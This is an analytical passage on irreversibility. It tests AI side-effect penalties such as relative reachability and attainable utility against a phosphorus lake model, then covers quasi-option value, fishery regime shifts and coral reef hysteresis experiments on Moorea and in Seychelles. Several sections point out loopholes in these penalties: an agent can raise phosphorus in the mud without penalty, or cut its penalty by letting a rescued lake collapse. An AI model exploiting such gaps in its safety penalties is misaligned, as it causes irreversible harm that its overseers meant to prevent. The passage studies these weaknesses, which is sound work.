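A slow variable, such as phosphorus in the mud, creates a problem that the gridworlds did not test. Let m be the amount stored, and let m* be the amount beyond which the lake cannot recover. The undiscounted reachability of clear water from the turbid lake is 1 while m is below m* and 0 once m is above it. With the stepwise baseline, the score for adding a small amount a is

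R(m) − R(m + a)

This score is zero unless that one addition crosses m*. If a hundred equal additions together put the lake's earlier state out of reach, the one that crosses m* scores 1 and the other ninety-nine score 0. Any later addition also scores 0, even if it makes the lake harder to restore by dredging.

The model lake shows how discounting affects the score. Suppose the lake is already turbid at P = 1.87, the minimum load is 0.10, and each further year of heavy discharge raises the maximum recycling rate r by 0.01, starting from 1. The manager can no longer clear the lake once r passes about 1.051. Each score below is the loss of reachability compared with not discharging that year.

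| Year of discharge | Years to return afterwards | Score, undiscounted | Score at 0.99 | Score at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 13 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 16 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 22 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 5 | about 77 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 6 | never | 1 | 0.46 | 0.0003 |
| 7 | never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, discounting helps considerably. The score rises each year and jumps in year 5, when the lake can still recover. A factor of 0.90 is worse in one respect, because the discharge that removes the lake's last way to recover scores almost nothing. An agent that had accepted the penalty in year 5 would accept the one in year 6 for a tiny gain.

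In each column, the scores add up to the reachability the agent had at the start. Discounting can spread this loss over the years but cannot increase it. With a discount factor of 0.90, the total is 0.35, because discounting over the ten-year return has already reduced the lake's value by 65 per cent.

Even the useful column depends on knowing r very precisely. At year 5, r is 1.05, which is 0.001 below the boundary. An agent that underestimated r by 1 per cent would calculate a return time of about 22 years, when the true one is 77.

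No discount helps while the lake is still clear, because clear water is zero steps away and so has a reachability of 1 however much phosphorus the mud holds. The agent could raise r past 1.051 without penalty, even though a manager limited to a load of 0.10 could then no longer undo a large enough flood of phosphorus.

Rollouts don't fix this either, because at a steady load of 0.3 the simulated lake stays clear for ever whether r is 1 or 1.2. They are good at detecting a collapse that is already under way. Suppose an agent opens an outfall that raises the load from 0.30 to 0.55, and it stays open if the agent does nothing more. If the farms need a load of 0.15, the lake passes the point of no return after about eight years. With the rollout weighted at 0.99, the action scores 0.92, even though the water looks almost unchanged at first.

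Relative reachability over all states can account for the mud if the designer includes it in the state. If nobody can remove the phosphorus, each addition makes every state with less of it unreachable. In a clear lake, the first addition then scores about as much as the one that crosses the boundary, so the penalty discourages discharge in general but doesn't indicate when the boundary is near. If the phosphorus drains away, even over centuries, the undiscounted score returns to zero.

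### "Doing nothing" for an agent that already pollutes

Every score in the last table assumes that doing nothing means not discharging. For Ely before 1973, doing nothing would more naturally have meant making no new decision and letting the sewage keep flowing. With that baseline, discharging is the same as doing nothing, so every score in the table would be zero. The same ambiguity applies to a fishing fleet, for which doing nothing could mean staying in port or landing the same catch as last year.

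Krakovna and colleagues recognised the difficulty in 2018. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the stepwise penalty would not penalise the agent for spilling it. They argued in 2020 that a baseline should represent what happens by default and need not be safe, because the agent does not cause the default outcome. That is reasonable for a robot just placed in someone's kitchen, but an agent that takes over a town's sewage works would have the existing pollution as its default and no reason to stop it.

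Lindner and colleagues call the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. They consider using a policy that experts know to be safe, although experts cannot always supply one. For a lake, this might be the minimum farm load, with the rest of the sewage treated. The designer would then need to know which loads are safe, which is much of what the score was supposed to estimate.

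The baseline also affects how repairs are scored. Attainable utility penalizes any change in how attainable a goal is, including the improvement when a clean-up restores fishing and swimming. With the inaction baseline, a manager rewarded for rescuing a lake that would have collapsed has the same incentive as the agent with the vase, and could reduce the penalty by letting the lake collapse afterwards.

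### Averages and small risks

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight. Suppose a designer describes the lake by 100 levels of phosphorus, from 0.02 to 2.00, and the farms need a load of 0.15. From the clear state at P = 0.25, the agent can reach every level from 0.20 upwards. After a collapse, it cannot bring P below about 1.30, so it has lost access to 56 levels and the undiscounted score is 0.56. If the designer extends the list to 4.00 by adding 100 levels of more turbid water, the score for the same collapse falls to 0.28.

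The average also depends on what else the agent has already lost. Ten lakes, each either clear or irreversibly turbid, have 1,024 possible combinations. The first collapse puts half of them out of reach and scores 0.5. With the stepwise baseline, the second scores 0.25, and the collapse of the last clear lake scores about 0.001, although people might value that lake most. Relative reachability distinguishes one broken vase from a hundred, but each additional loss scores lower.

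The formula also doesn't distinguish good states from bad ones. If a permanent sewage diversion made turbid water unreachable, the formula would count that as a loss of options. Lindner and colleagues give the related example of a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of its waste. This penalty may favour a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from people's judgements.

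Averaging can also give a small risk of permanent loss the same score as a short delay. At a discount of 0.99, a certain delay of one year reduces the reachability of clear water from 1 to 0.99. So does a 1 per cent chance of losing clear water for ever, with no delay otherwise. An agent that takes that risk every year has about a 40 per cent chance of losing clear water for ever within 50 years. Taking the risk might still be right if β gave permanent loss the correct weight, but the agent cannot tell from the score whether it is accepting a delay or a risk of permanent loss. A hard limit on the chance of collapse would distinguish the two.

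### What a target and a restoration cost would mend

Krakovna and colleagues report that they could compute relative reachability exactly only in gridworlds, because the calculation needs the reachability of every state from every other. A lake with 100 levels of phosphorus in the water and 100 in the mud has 10,000 states and 100 million pairs of states. The exact version of their 2020 method, which rewards an agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, ran out of memory in a gridworld with three boxes and three coins. An agent using an approximate version still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without it.

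A target set would reduce this burden. The manager would compute only the capture basin, which is the set of states from which the lake can return to clear water, instead of the routes from every state to every other. The score would also no longer depend on how many kinds of turbid water the designer listed. However, the designer would have to say what matters, which these measures were meant to avoid. That seems acceptable for a lake, because a council can usually say that it wants clear water, whereas a household could hardly list every object a robot might break.

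Discounted reachability accounts for the time a return takes but not for what the agent gives up on the way. Krakovna and colleagues propose adding a term for those losses, which a restoration cost already includes. A restoration cost would distinguish a ten-year recovery that ruins the farms from one that leaves them in business. It could also be infinite for a permanent loss, whereas reachability with a discount factor of 0.90 is almost the same for a permanent loss as for a slow return.

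Recent work on software agents also sorts actions by how hard they are to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for with some loss, and those with no remedy. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent for its own scheme for recording whether an agent can undo each call to a software tool. Fixed labels suit sending an email better than discharging phosphorus, because the same discharge in the example above belongs in one class in year 5 and another in year 6.

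For the clear lake, the cost has to be calculated from a state other than the current one. Martin's version uses the worst shock up to some size, so here it would be the cost of restoring the lake after a flood. If the flood raised P to 1.87 and the minimum load were 0.10, the return would take 10 years with r = 1 and about 77 with r = 1.05, and it would be impossible with r = 1.06. The cost would therefore rise while the water was still clear, which none of the reachability scores for clear water did.

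Using a target or a restoration cost still requires a model. Krakovna and colleagues gave their 2018 agent a perfect simulator of what would happen if it did nothing. Estimating a restoration cost requires at least as much, because the model must also predict the recovery.

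## Price the options an action closes

A restoration cost estimates what it would take to undo an action, based on what the manager knows today. A manager who waits may know more next year, but can use that knowledge only if the choice is still open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that keeping the choice open has economic value, and the economist Claude Henry reached the same idea independently that year. When a project is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, such as building on wild land, an analyst who replaces those consequences with their average leaves out the chance to learn more before choosing. This biases the comparison towards building. Arrow and Fisher called the omitted value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

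### A two-period lake

Suppose a council is deciding whether to let farms discharge phosphorus into a clear lake. The discharge is worth 10 in each of two periods. With probability 0.3 the lake is fragile and the discharge will make it collapse. The loss is 60 if the discharge starts now and 30 if it starts next period, because waiting means the council loses clear water for one period instead of two. Otherwise the lake is sturdy and the discharge does it no harm.

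| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 60 | 2 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 10 − 0.3 × 30 | 1 |
| Wait and learn whether the lake is fragile | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |

In the last row, the council starts discharging only if the lake turns out to be sturdy. The quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to waiting, 7 − 1 = 6. In general, if B(d, θ) is the payoff from a later decision d when the lake's true condition is θ,

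quasi-option value = E[max over d of B(d, θ)] − max over d of E[B(d, θ)]

In the first term, the council learns θ before it chooses, and in the second it makes a single choice based on the average. The difference is never negative, because the council can always ignore what it learns.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain this value as a tax on development that corrects the choice of someone who ignores learning. A council that ignored learning would value starting now at 2 and waiting at 1, so it would start now. A tax of 6 reduces the value of starting to −4, so the council waits. The difference between 1 and −4 is 5, which is the true advantage of waiting.

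Starting now can still be the better choice when the quasi-option value is positive. If the first period's discharge were worth 18 instead of 10, starting now would be worth 10, compared with 7 for waiting. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's point that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which are then "balanced against costs in the usual way".

A council that has already allowed for learning should not add the tax either. In the case just described, the tax would cut the value of starting now from 10 to 4, and the council would wait when it should start. Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that AI systems built to maximise expected value will underweight quasi-option value and commit too early. That is true of a system that treats the decision as a single calculation, but a system that plans for what it will learn has already accounted for the 6 that the tax would subtract.

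In *The Hysteresis Phenomenon and Benefit Evaluation for Pollution Control in Aquatic Ecosystems*, Fisher and Hanemann apply the argument to lakes, including Shagawa Lake, and extend it to partial information. Suppose a survey of the mud correctly identifies either kind of lake with probability q. If the council follows the survey, waiting is worth 13q − 6, which exceeds 2 once q is above 0.62. Even a fairly poor survey, or an early-warning signal of similar quality, could therefore justify waiting if it came in time.

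The same paper shows that the correction is smaller when pollution can continue for longer before the damage becomes irreversible. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a quasi-option value of 6 that arises ten years from now is worth 3.7 today.

### The option value of Dixit and Pindyck

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) compares an opportunity to invest with a call option, which is the right, without the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds a similar right, and uses it up by building. Economists call such opportunities real options. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is how much more the opportunity is worth when the firm can choose when to invest than when it must decide now or never.

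A council that had to decide now or never would start, with an expected value of 2. If it can wait and learn, it gets 7, so this option value is the difference, 5. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that the two measures are formally equivalent, but here they differ by 1. His derivation cancels terms that are equal only if waiting is the better choice both with and without learning. For this lake, a council that will learn nothing does better to start now, and the measures differ by the 1 it would lose by waiting.

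The 5 is also the most the council should pay for the survey. An agent that used 6 as its limit would overpay.

### When only a collapse reveals the tipping point

The value of 7 depends on the council being able to learn about the lake without polluting it. In the one-equation lake model, readings taken in clear water contain almost no information about recycling from the mud. If the council can detect the tipping point only when the lake crosses it, the council learns nothing by waiting. Waiting is then worth 1 again, the quasi-option value is zero, and starting now is better. The only remaining reason to leave the lake alone is the expected damage. With these costs, starting now is worth less than never starting only if the chance that the lake is fragile is above one third.

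Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, because the information comes only from development. They accept that it strengthens the case for some development, as when an oil company drills a few exploratory wells. They also argue that people can usually study environmental costs separately, for example by testing wild plants for medical uses before anyone clears the land. Learning by development is harder in a lake with a tipping point, because a trial discharge well below that point reveals little about it, and one that exceeds it causes the collapse.

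Carpenter simulated this problem in the 2003 book chapter *Can We Predict Thresholds Without Crossing Them?* The simulated managers knew the correct equations for the lake but had to re-estimate some of the parameters each year. He started the lake near its tipping point and ran each of five strategies 1,000 times. The lake collapsed in roughly 70 per cent of runs when managers adjusted the phosphorus load by trial and error, and also when they experimented with it deliberately. It collapsed in about 5 per cent of runs under a precautionary rule, which had managers cut the load after an unusually large inflow or when they estimated that recycling supplied more than 1 per cent of the phosphorus in the water.

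The cautious managers learned little, because estimates of recycling became much more accurate only in runs where the lake collapsed, even though Carpenter made learning easier than it would be in practice. The 5 per cent figure is probably too optimistic for a real lake, because his managers could make drastic cuts within a year and nobody can cut farm runoff that fast.

Carpenter's proposed solution is to experiment on a few lakes when a region has many similar ones. Suppose there are ten lakes like the council's, either all fragile or all sturdy. Starting to discharge into all ten now is worth 20. Starting with one, and adding the other nine next period only if the first stays clear, is worth 2 + 9 × 7 = 65. This carries a 30 per cent chance of sacrificing one lake. The calculation assumes that the lakes are alike and that the first will collapse within one period if it is fragile, but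 phosphorus can build up in mud for decades before the water turns cloudy.

Planning software for simulated robots has the same limit. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* tests branching, which lets a planner prepare different later actions for different observations. In four tasks where the agent could fall through a floor or break its arm without warning, branching raised success by only 1 to 4 percentage points. In another task, one of two doors was locked and a switch showed which. With a perfect simulator, branching raised success in that task from 59 to 87 per cent. A wrong guess at the doors only wasted time, so this is indirect evidence about permanent losses. But the reason for the difference also applies to the lake: an observation can help only if it arrives while the agent can still change course.

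### How managers who learn can still cause a collapse

Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2003) modelled managers who updated their beliefs from lake data and chose the phosphorus load with the highest expected value. According to *The Lake Problem*, an online introduction to lake models, these managers could still cause periodic collapses.

Bond and Loomis (2008), in *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning*, describe what the managers believed. They weighed two theories, one in which the mud never recycles phosphorus and one in which it always does. The lake itself recycled phosphorus only above a threshold, which neither theory contained. A version of the model that Bond and Loomis adapted is

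next year's P = kP + n + L + R (only if P is at or above the threshold) + chance variation

Here k is the share of phosphorus that stays in the water, n the natural inflow, L the load from farms and R the amount recycled. The yearly payoff is wL − P², where w is the value of farming.

To illustrate the cycle with invented numbers, let k = 0.5, n = 0.1, R = 0.3 and w = 3.6, with the threshold at P = 1.0 and chance variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. Managers who believe that the mud never recycles phosphorus will calculate that a steady load of 0.35, which holds P at 0.90, gives the highest payoff. They expect harm to increase gradually with phosphorus, so they see no reason to keep P well below 1.0. From 0.90, the lake has a 16 per cent chance of crossing the threshold in the next year. A load of 0.29 would lower that chance to about 1.4 per cent and reduce the yearly payoff by only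 3 per cent.

Once the lake crosses the threshold, recycling pushes P towards 1.5. The two theories' predictions then differ by three standard deviations, so a typical turbid year multiplies the odds in favour of constant recycling by about 90. Each clear year had divided those odds by the same factor, so managers who had seen ten clear years would need about ten turbid years to change their minds.

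When they do, the best load under their new theory is 0.05. P falls below 1.0 in three years, recycling stops, and the water becomes clearer than constant recycling would allow. The data fit the first theory better again, so the managers eventually raise the load to 0.35 and the lake returns to the edge.

The managers update their beliefs and calculate correctly, given their two theories. But neither theory includes a threshold, so they place no value on staying away from one, and no amount of data can lead them to a theory they never considered.

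Bond and Loomis gave their managers two theories, one with a threshold at P = 0.2 and the other with a threshold at P = 0.7. Some managers updated their beliefs only after acting, while others also considered in advance what each action would teach them. Planning for learning made some experimentation worthwhile over a wide range of conditions, but the expected gain was small.

### When learning favours more pollution

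Protecting a lake can also require an irreversible commitment. The OECD gives fishing fleets as an example of equipment with only one use, and a sewage treatment plant is similarly specialized. Suppose farms are already discharging into the lake, and a plant that would stop the harm costs 15 and has no resale value. As before, the lake has a 0.3 probability of being fragile, in which case pollution causes a loss of 30 in each of two periods. The expected loss from never building is 18, which exceeds the cost of the plant, so a council that will learn nothing more about the lake should build now.

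If the council will learn next period whether the lake is fragile, it can wait and build only if necessary. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × (30 + 15) = 13.5, which is less than the 15 it costs to build now, so the chance to learn justifies another period of pollution. If the first period of pollution caused all 60 of the damage permanently, waiting would have an expected cost of 0.3 × 60 = 18, and the council should build now. The decision depends on whether the pollution or the spending is harder to undo.

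Charles Kolstad made this argument about greenhouse gases in the 1990s and pointed out that money spent on cutting emissions is also sunk. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph (1997) showed that the prospect of learning about climate damage can justify higher emissions today. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some of the earlier conclusions need changing when the choice is among many levels of development rather than all or nothing.

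### Using a fishery that may collapse

The danger of a collapse does not always justify lighter use either. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, modelled a fishery that might suddenly change state. Let x be the stock of fish, G(x) its natural growth, i the discount rate, p the price of fish and h(x) the chance per year of a shift. V₁ and V₂ are the values of the fishery before and after the shift. At the best stock level, their conditions give

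G′(x) = i + h(x)[1 − V₂′(x)/p] + h′(x)[V₁(x) − V₂(x)]/p

Without any threat, the best stock is where G′(x) = i, so that one more fish left in the water yields the same return as money in the bank. Each extra fish adds less growth as the stock rises, so anything that increases the right-hand side means leaving fewer fish in the water.

The middle term covers fish that a shift would destroy. If a shift kills all the fish, V₂′ is zero and the chance of a shift acts like a higher discount rate, which makes it better to catch them sooner. If the shift only slows growth, people can still sell the fish at the same price, so V₂′ equals p and the term vanishes. The last term appears only if a larger stock makes a shift less likely, in which case it is negative and makes it better to keep more fish.

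The table applies the condition to an example growth curve from the paper, in which the shift reduces the largest stock the water can support from 1 to 0.75. The discount rate and the yearly chance of a shift at a stock of 0.5 are both 5 per cent. Without the threat of a shift, the best stock would be 0.475.

| What the shift does | Chance of a shift is fixed | Chance falls slightly as the stock grows | Chance falls steeply as the stock grows |
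|---|---|---|---|
| Kills all the fish | 0.450 | 0.462 | 0.587 |
| Slows their growth | 0.475 | 0.478 | 0.503 |

"Slightly" means that the chance of collapse falls by 0.1 percentage points for every extra 0.1 of stock, and "steeply" means that it falls by 1 percentage point. To decide whether to fish more, less or the same amount, an agent would need to know not only that a collapse is possible but also what survives it and how much its own catch affects the risk. Polasky and colleagues also describe work by Brozovic and Schlenker (2008), in which greater natural variability justifies more precaution up to a point and less beyond it, because managers can do little to prevent a collapse in a very erratic system.

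These fishery models treat the shift as permanent. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (To, 2026) allows recovery, but only once the stock has risen to a higher threshold than the one at which it collapsed. The best plan may be to hold the stock exactly at the collapse threshold, where a tiny drop sends it into slow growth. The manager can always restore the stock by harvesting little enough for long enough, but if slow growth makes that too costly, the best plan is never to restore it, and even a small accidental drop leads to a permanent loss.

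A simpler case shows how the discount rate affects this choice. Suppose a healthy fishery earns 10 a year, a collapsed one earns 4, and recovery requires a complete closure for T years. The closure pays only if T is below 18 years at a discount rate of 5 per cent, or below 46 years at 2 per cent. A 36-year closure would therefore be worthwhile at 2 per cent but not at 5 per cent. Anyone who estimates return time by assuming the best available management should therefore state whether anyone would have a reason to carry it out.

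### Compared with reachability

Relative reachability would treat To's collapsed stock as recoverable, because an agent could restore it if it tried. The expected-value calculation also accounts for whether the agent would want to restore it.

In the two-period lake, if a collapse is permanent, starting the discharge lowers the undiscounted reachability of clear water by 0.3, whether the collapse costs 60 or 6 and whether or not a survey is due next period. But if the collapse cost only 6, or 3 after a delay, the council should start now, for an expected value of 18.2. Learning would be worth nothing, because the council would discharge even if it learned that the lake was fragile. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli's penalty allows for learning about the agent's goal, but not about the lake.

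In return, the council has to supply two numbers that it would not need to judge reachability, one of which is a value for clear water. With the other figures unchanged and the survey available, the council should wait if starting now would risk a loss of more than about 43, and otherwise start now.

The other is a prior, a probability for each possible tipping point before the evidence comes in. Reachability can average over chance events such as floods, but it takes the model of the lake as given. Managers may not be able to agree on a prior. In *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, Singh, Reed and Keller describe lakes with thresholds as cases where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, a single probability distribution. Managers would have to base a prior mainly on evidence from the mud and from other lakes.

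The council may not need an exact estimate of the chance that the lake is fragile. With the survey due next period, waiting is better whenever that chance is above 0.2. Members who put it at 0.25 and at 0.6 can agree to wait, but a member who puts it at 0.1 will still want to start.

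## Test the way back by experiment on coral reefs

A council that wants to know whether its clear lake is fragile has to rely mostly on evidence from other lakes. Coral reef ecologists can test recovery more directly by putting small patches of reef into either state, changing the conditions and seeing which patches recover. These experiments damage only a few square metres of reef.

Corals compete for space with seaweed (large, fleshy macroalgae). Fish that eat algae normally keep seaweed scarce. If people catch too many of these fish, or a storm or heatwave kills the coral and leaves bare rock, seaweed can spread over the reef and stop young corals from settling. The driver in the experiments below is the loss of grazing, so hysteresis would mean that removing seaweed takes more grazing than keeping it out.

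### What counts as proof

The strongest test of hysteresis is to start matched plots in each of the two states and expose both sets to the same range of driver levels. Suppose an experimenter had many copies of the lake with b = 0.8, half of them clear and half turbid. At a steady load of 0.1 they would all end up clear, and at 0.6 they would all end up turbid. At 0.3 each would stay in its original state. By trying enough loads, the experimenter could find both ends of the range in which either state can persist, 0.144 and 0.510. If every lake had started clear, the experimenter would find only the load at which they collapse.

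Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, accept this design and three others as conclusive. In the other three, an experimenter raises and lowers the driver to see whether the thresholds differ by direction, disturbs a system to see whether it fails to return, or treats plots identically to see whether they diverge by chance.

The result also has to last. Schröder and colleagues use Connell and Sousa's 1983 standard, which counts a state as stable only if it persists at least until all the individuals present at the start have been replaced (one complete turnover). That takes months for a seaweed that lives less than a year, but for corals that live for decades it would take longer than most research grants last. Shorter experiments can test whether the conditions for alternative states exist, which Petraitis and Latham (1999)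 called the "origin" of those states, but not whether the states persist.

Of the 35 experiments that Schröder and colleagues reviewed, 14 were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Thirteen of the rest found alternative stable states and eight found none. Ten of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments found them, compared with three of the nine in the field. None of the marine experiments found any. *Detection of alternative stable states in marine communities* (Petraitis and Dudgeon, 2004) described the marine results as mixed, with conflicting interpretations.

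### The grazing that prevents seaweed and the grazing that removes it

Moorea is a volcanic island in French Polynesia, with a barrier reef around a shallow lagoon. Between 2007 and 2010, coral-eating starfish and then a cyclone cut coral cover on the outer slope, or fore reef, from about 35 per cent to under 5 per cent. In *Coral Reef Resilience, Tipping Points and the Strength of Herbivory* (2016), Holbrook, Schmitt and colleagues used the bare slope to measure how much grazing it takes to keep seaweed out.

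The team set up 60 plots of terracotta tiles at a depth of 12 metres. Ten plots were open to all fish, and ten had partial sides to check whether the cage itself made a difference. The other 40 were inside wire cages with openings of 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 10 centimetres, which let in progressively larger fish. To measure grazing, the team filmed each type of plot for about 15 hours and multiplied the weight of each visiting fish by the time it stayed.

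After three years, tiles in the cages with the smallest openings carried 81 milligrams of algae per square centimetre, and tiles in the cages with 5-centimetre openings carried 25. All the other tiles had very little. Grazing failed to control the seaweed only when it fell to about 10 to 15 per cent of its normal level.

That margin may be smaller elsewhere on the slope. Of the six sites the team surveyed, the experimental site had the greatest weight of plant-eating fish, nearly three times that of the lowest site. If grazing is proportional to the weight of fish, the same threshold would be roughly 30 to 45 per cent of normal grazing at the lowest site.

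Every tile in that experiment started without seaweed, so the experiment tested change in only one direction. Schmitt, Holbrook and colleagues (2019) tested both directions in *Experimental support for alternative attractors on coral reefs*. They glued adult *Turbinaria ornata*, a tough brown seaweed, to some tiles at the density found on heavily overgrown reefs. The other tiles started with turf, a thin layer of closely cropped algae on which young corals can settle. The team ran both treatments on the fore reef and in the lagoon, at five levels of grazing from none to normal.

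| | Fore reef | Lagoon |
|---|---|---|
| Plots per grazing level, seaweed start | 5 | 5 |
| Plots per grazing level, turf start | 10 | 3 |
| Duration, seaweed start | 12 months | 24 months |
| Duration, turf start | 36 months | 24 months |
| Levels that kept seaweed out | the highest three, and partly the fourth | the highest three |
| Levels that removed grown seaweed | the highest three | none completely |

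On the fore reef, the starting state affected the result only at the second-lowest level of grazing. Normal grazing there was far above that level, so it would both prevent seaweed and remove it. In the lagoon, plots that started with seaweed still had 30 per cent of the maximum amount at the middle level of grazing, and 5 to 12 per cent at the two highest. Normal grazing in the lagoon was enough to keep seaweed out but not to remove it completely, which put the lagoon at the edge of the range where the starting state affects the result (hysteresis).

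The evidence for hysteresis on the fore reef is a little weaker than it looks in the table. The turf plots there match the 2016 experiment in number, depth and duration, so they are probably the same plots and not independent confirmation. They also ran three times as long as the plots that started with seaweed. But even the shorter run covered at least two complete turnovers of *Turbinaria*, and the lagoon plots covered at least five.

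### Clearing whole patch reefs

A remnant of 5 to 12 per cent leaves some doubt whether a full stand of seaweed could last under normal grazing. Schmitt and colleagues therefore experimented on 60 natural patch reefs in the lagoon, each 1 to 4 square metres and covered in *Turbinaria*. They left 15 alone. On another 15 they removed everything except plants shorter than 3 centimetres, to imitate large waves, which tear off the buoyant adult plants. They stripped the other 30 completely, as a cyclone might.

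After 26 months, *Turbinaria* again dominated 13 of the 15 reefs that kept their young plants, but only one of the 30 stripped reefs. The other 29 stripped reefs still had almost none a year later, although the team had not changed the grazing fish or the water there.

Schmitt and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations, that the clearing had made the rock unsuitable for seaweed and that no spores had reached it. They had put a small cage over part of the surface on half of the stripped reefs. Seaweed grew back to about 20 times the density inside the cages as outside, because fish were keeping it off the uncaged rock.

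The reason appears to be that fish eat young *Turbinaria* but mostly avoid the adults, which are tough and chemically defended. Most young plants settle within 20 centimetres of their parents, where the adults shelter them. *Macroalgae size refuge from herbivory promotes alternative stable states on coral reefs* presents a model in which this protection is enough to produce two stable states.

The turf on the stripped reefs was only a temporary stage in the return to coral. Schmitt, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the precariousness of coral recovery*, followed cleared and overgrown reefs for five years. Coral built up 3.5 times as fast on the cleared reefs, and seaweed could not spread there until the team cut grazing by more than half. This is good evidence that the reefs could return to coral, but five years is too short to show a full turnover of coral.

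Managers can also use the clearing to restore reefs. Schmitt and colleagues considered it impractical to increase grazing enough to restore an overgrown lagoon reef, but divers restored small reefs by clearing them by hand once, with no change in grazing. They had to remove the young plants too. A manager who removed only the visible adults would have done most of the work and probably lost the reef again within two years.

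### Neighbouring reefs can differ

Both sites were on Moorea's north shore. An agent that gave the island a single score for reversibility would be too cautious about the fore reef, where grazing removes seaweed without help, too confident about the lagoon, or both.

Reversibility also varies within the lagoon. *Patterns and implications of spatial covariation in herbivore functions on resilience of coral reefs* (2025) distinguishes between grazers, such as parrotfish, which prevent seaweed from establishing, and browsers, such as unicornfish, which can eat mature seaweed. Across 20 lagoon sites, those with high grazing rates did not reliably have high browsing rates, and browsing determined whether a shift to seaweed could be reversed. Neither rate was correlated with the weight of the fish concerned. An ordinary fish count would therefore be a poor guide to recovery, and the estimate above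 for the poorest fore-reef site is uncertain for the same reason.

The mix of plant-eating fish can determine whether a reef has any hysteresis. The model in *Herbivore community function shapes resilience and bistability of coral reefs* has two stable states over only a narrow range of fishing levels when browsers start as 60 per cent of these fish, and that range disappears when they start at 70 per cent or more. Catching browsers while the reef still looks healthy could therefore make later damage harder to undo, much as a build-up of phosphorus in lake mud does.

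Results carry over even less well between oceans. In *Experiment mimics fishing on parrotfish*, Steneck, Arnold and Mumby (2014) put vertical pegs around settlement plates for young corals on two reefs in Belize. The pegs kept out only large parrotfish. Seaweed grew around them, and fewer corals settled. According to Holbrook and colleagues, when Mumby's group repeated the experiment on Moorea, smaller fish kept the seaweed under control. The Belize team reported hysteresis but derived it by combining their results with a simulation, so their finding is weaker evidence than the Moorea plots that started from both states.

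### What small plots miss

Grazing that protects a few cleared patches of reef from seaweed might fail to protect a whole cleared lagoon, because fish move between patches. They took about five times as many bites per unit of area on the stripped patch reefs as on the overgrown ones, probably because the cleared rock offered better feeding. If 10 per cent of a lagoon's reef is clear and the fish take a fixed number of bites in total, the clear patches receive about 3.6 times the average. If a cyclone stripped the whole lagoon, grazing on those patches would drop to the average, a fall of 72 per cent. In the 2022 experiment, seaweed grew out of control after grazing fell by more than half.

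Plant-eating fish can also multiply after coral dies. On Moorea's fore reef, their total weight more than doubled. If it doubled in the lagoon example, grazing on the cleared rock would fall by only 44 per cent and might be just enough. A plot of a few square metres would be too small to measure either the increase in fish or the fall in grazing.

Fishers also move between patches of reef. Other research on Moorea found that they preferred to catch parrotfish and unicornfish where there was little seaweed. In a model based on those preferences, fishing usually helped overgrown patches because fishers left the fish there alone. After widespread coral loss, however, fishing was concentrated on the few patches with the most coral and could tip them into seaweed too.

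Cage experiments can show that the rock is suitable for coral, but coral will return only if enough adults have survived elsewhere, within range, to supply larvae. Moorea's outer reefs had that supply. *Recovery of coral assemblages despite acute and recurrent disturbances on a South Central Pacific reef* reports that coral cover there fell from about 49 per cent in 2005 to under 1 per cent in 2010, and later returned to about 50 per cent at several sites. An isolated reef might not recover as well after the same loss.

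Tiles are also smoother than natural reef, so fish can clean them more easily. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge this but note that seaweed stayed scarce on the rough natural slope as well. Leaving out nutrients is a more serious limitation. Related research on Moorea found that seaweed had increased in many parts of the lagoon that received a lot of nitrogen from sewage and farming, even though plant-eating fish had become more abundant across the island. An experiment that varies only grazing cannot show how far such pollution moves the thresholds. The team also had to imitate a storm, because two or three years of observation could not include many rare ones.

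### Predicting which Seychelles reefs would recover

Seychelles provides evidence from whole reefs rather than plots. In 1998 a marine heatwave killed more than 90 per cent of the coral on the inner islands' reefs. Corals bleach in such heat, losing the algae that live inside them and supply most of their food, and many then die. *Predicting climate-driven regime shifts versus rebound potential in coral reefs* (Graham, Jennings and colleagues, 2015) reports surveys of 21 of these reefs in 1994, 2005, 2008 and 2011. In the surveys after the heatwave, 12 reefs were returning to coral and nine had shifted to seaweed. The two groups had not differed in coral or seaweed cover before the heatwave.

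The team tested 11 factors that might explain the outcome and kept five. For each of the five, the table gives the value at which recovery and a shift to seaweed were equally likely in the model, with the other factors held at their average.

| Condition | Recovery more likely | Year measured |
|---|---|---|
| Structural complexity, on a scale of 0 to 5 | above 3.1 | 1994 |
| Depth | below 6.6 m | does not change |
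| Plant-eating fish | above 177 kg per hectare | 2005 |
| Young corals | above 6.2 per square metre | 2011 |
| Ratio of carbon to nitrogen in seaweed (higher means less nutrient pollution) | above 38 | 2014 |

Structural complexity is how much height and how many crevices the reef has. A score of 3 means widespread relief of 30 to 60 centimetres.

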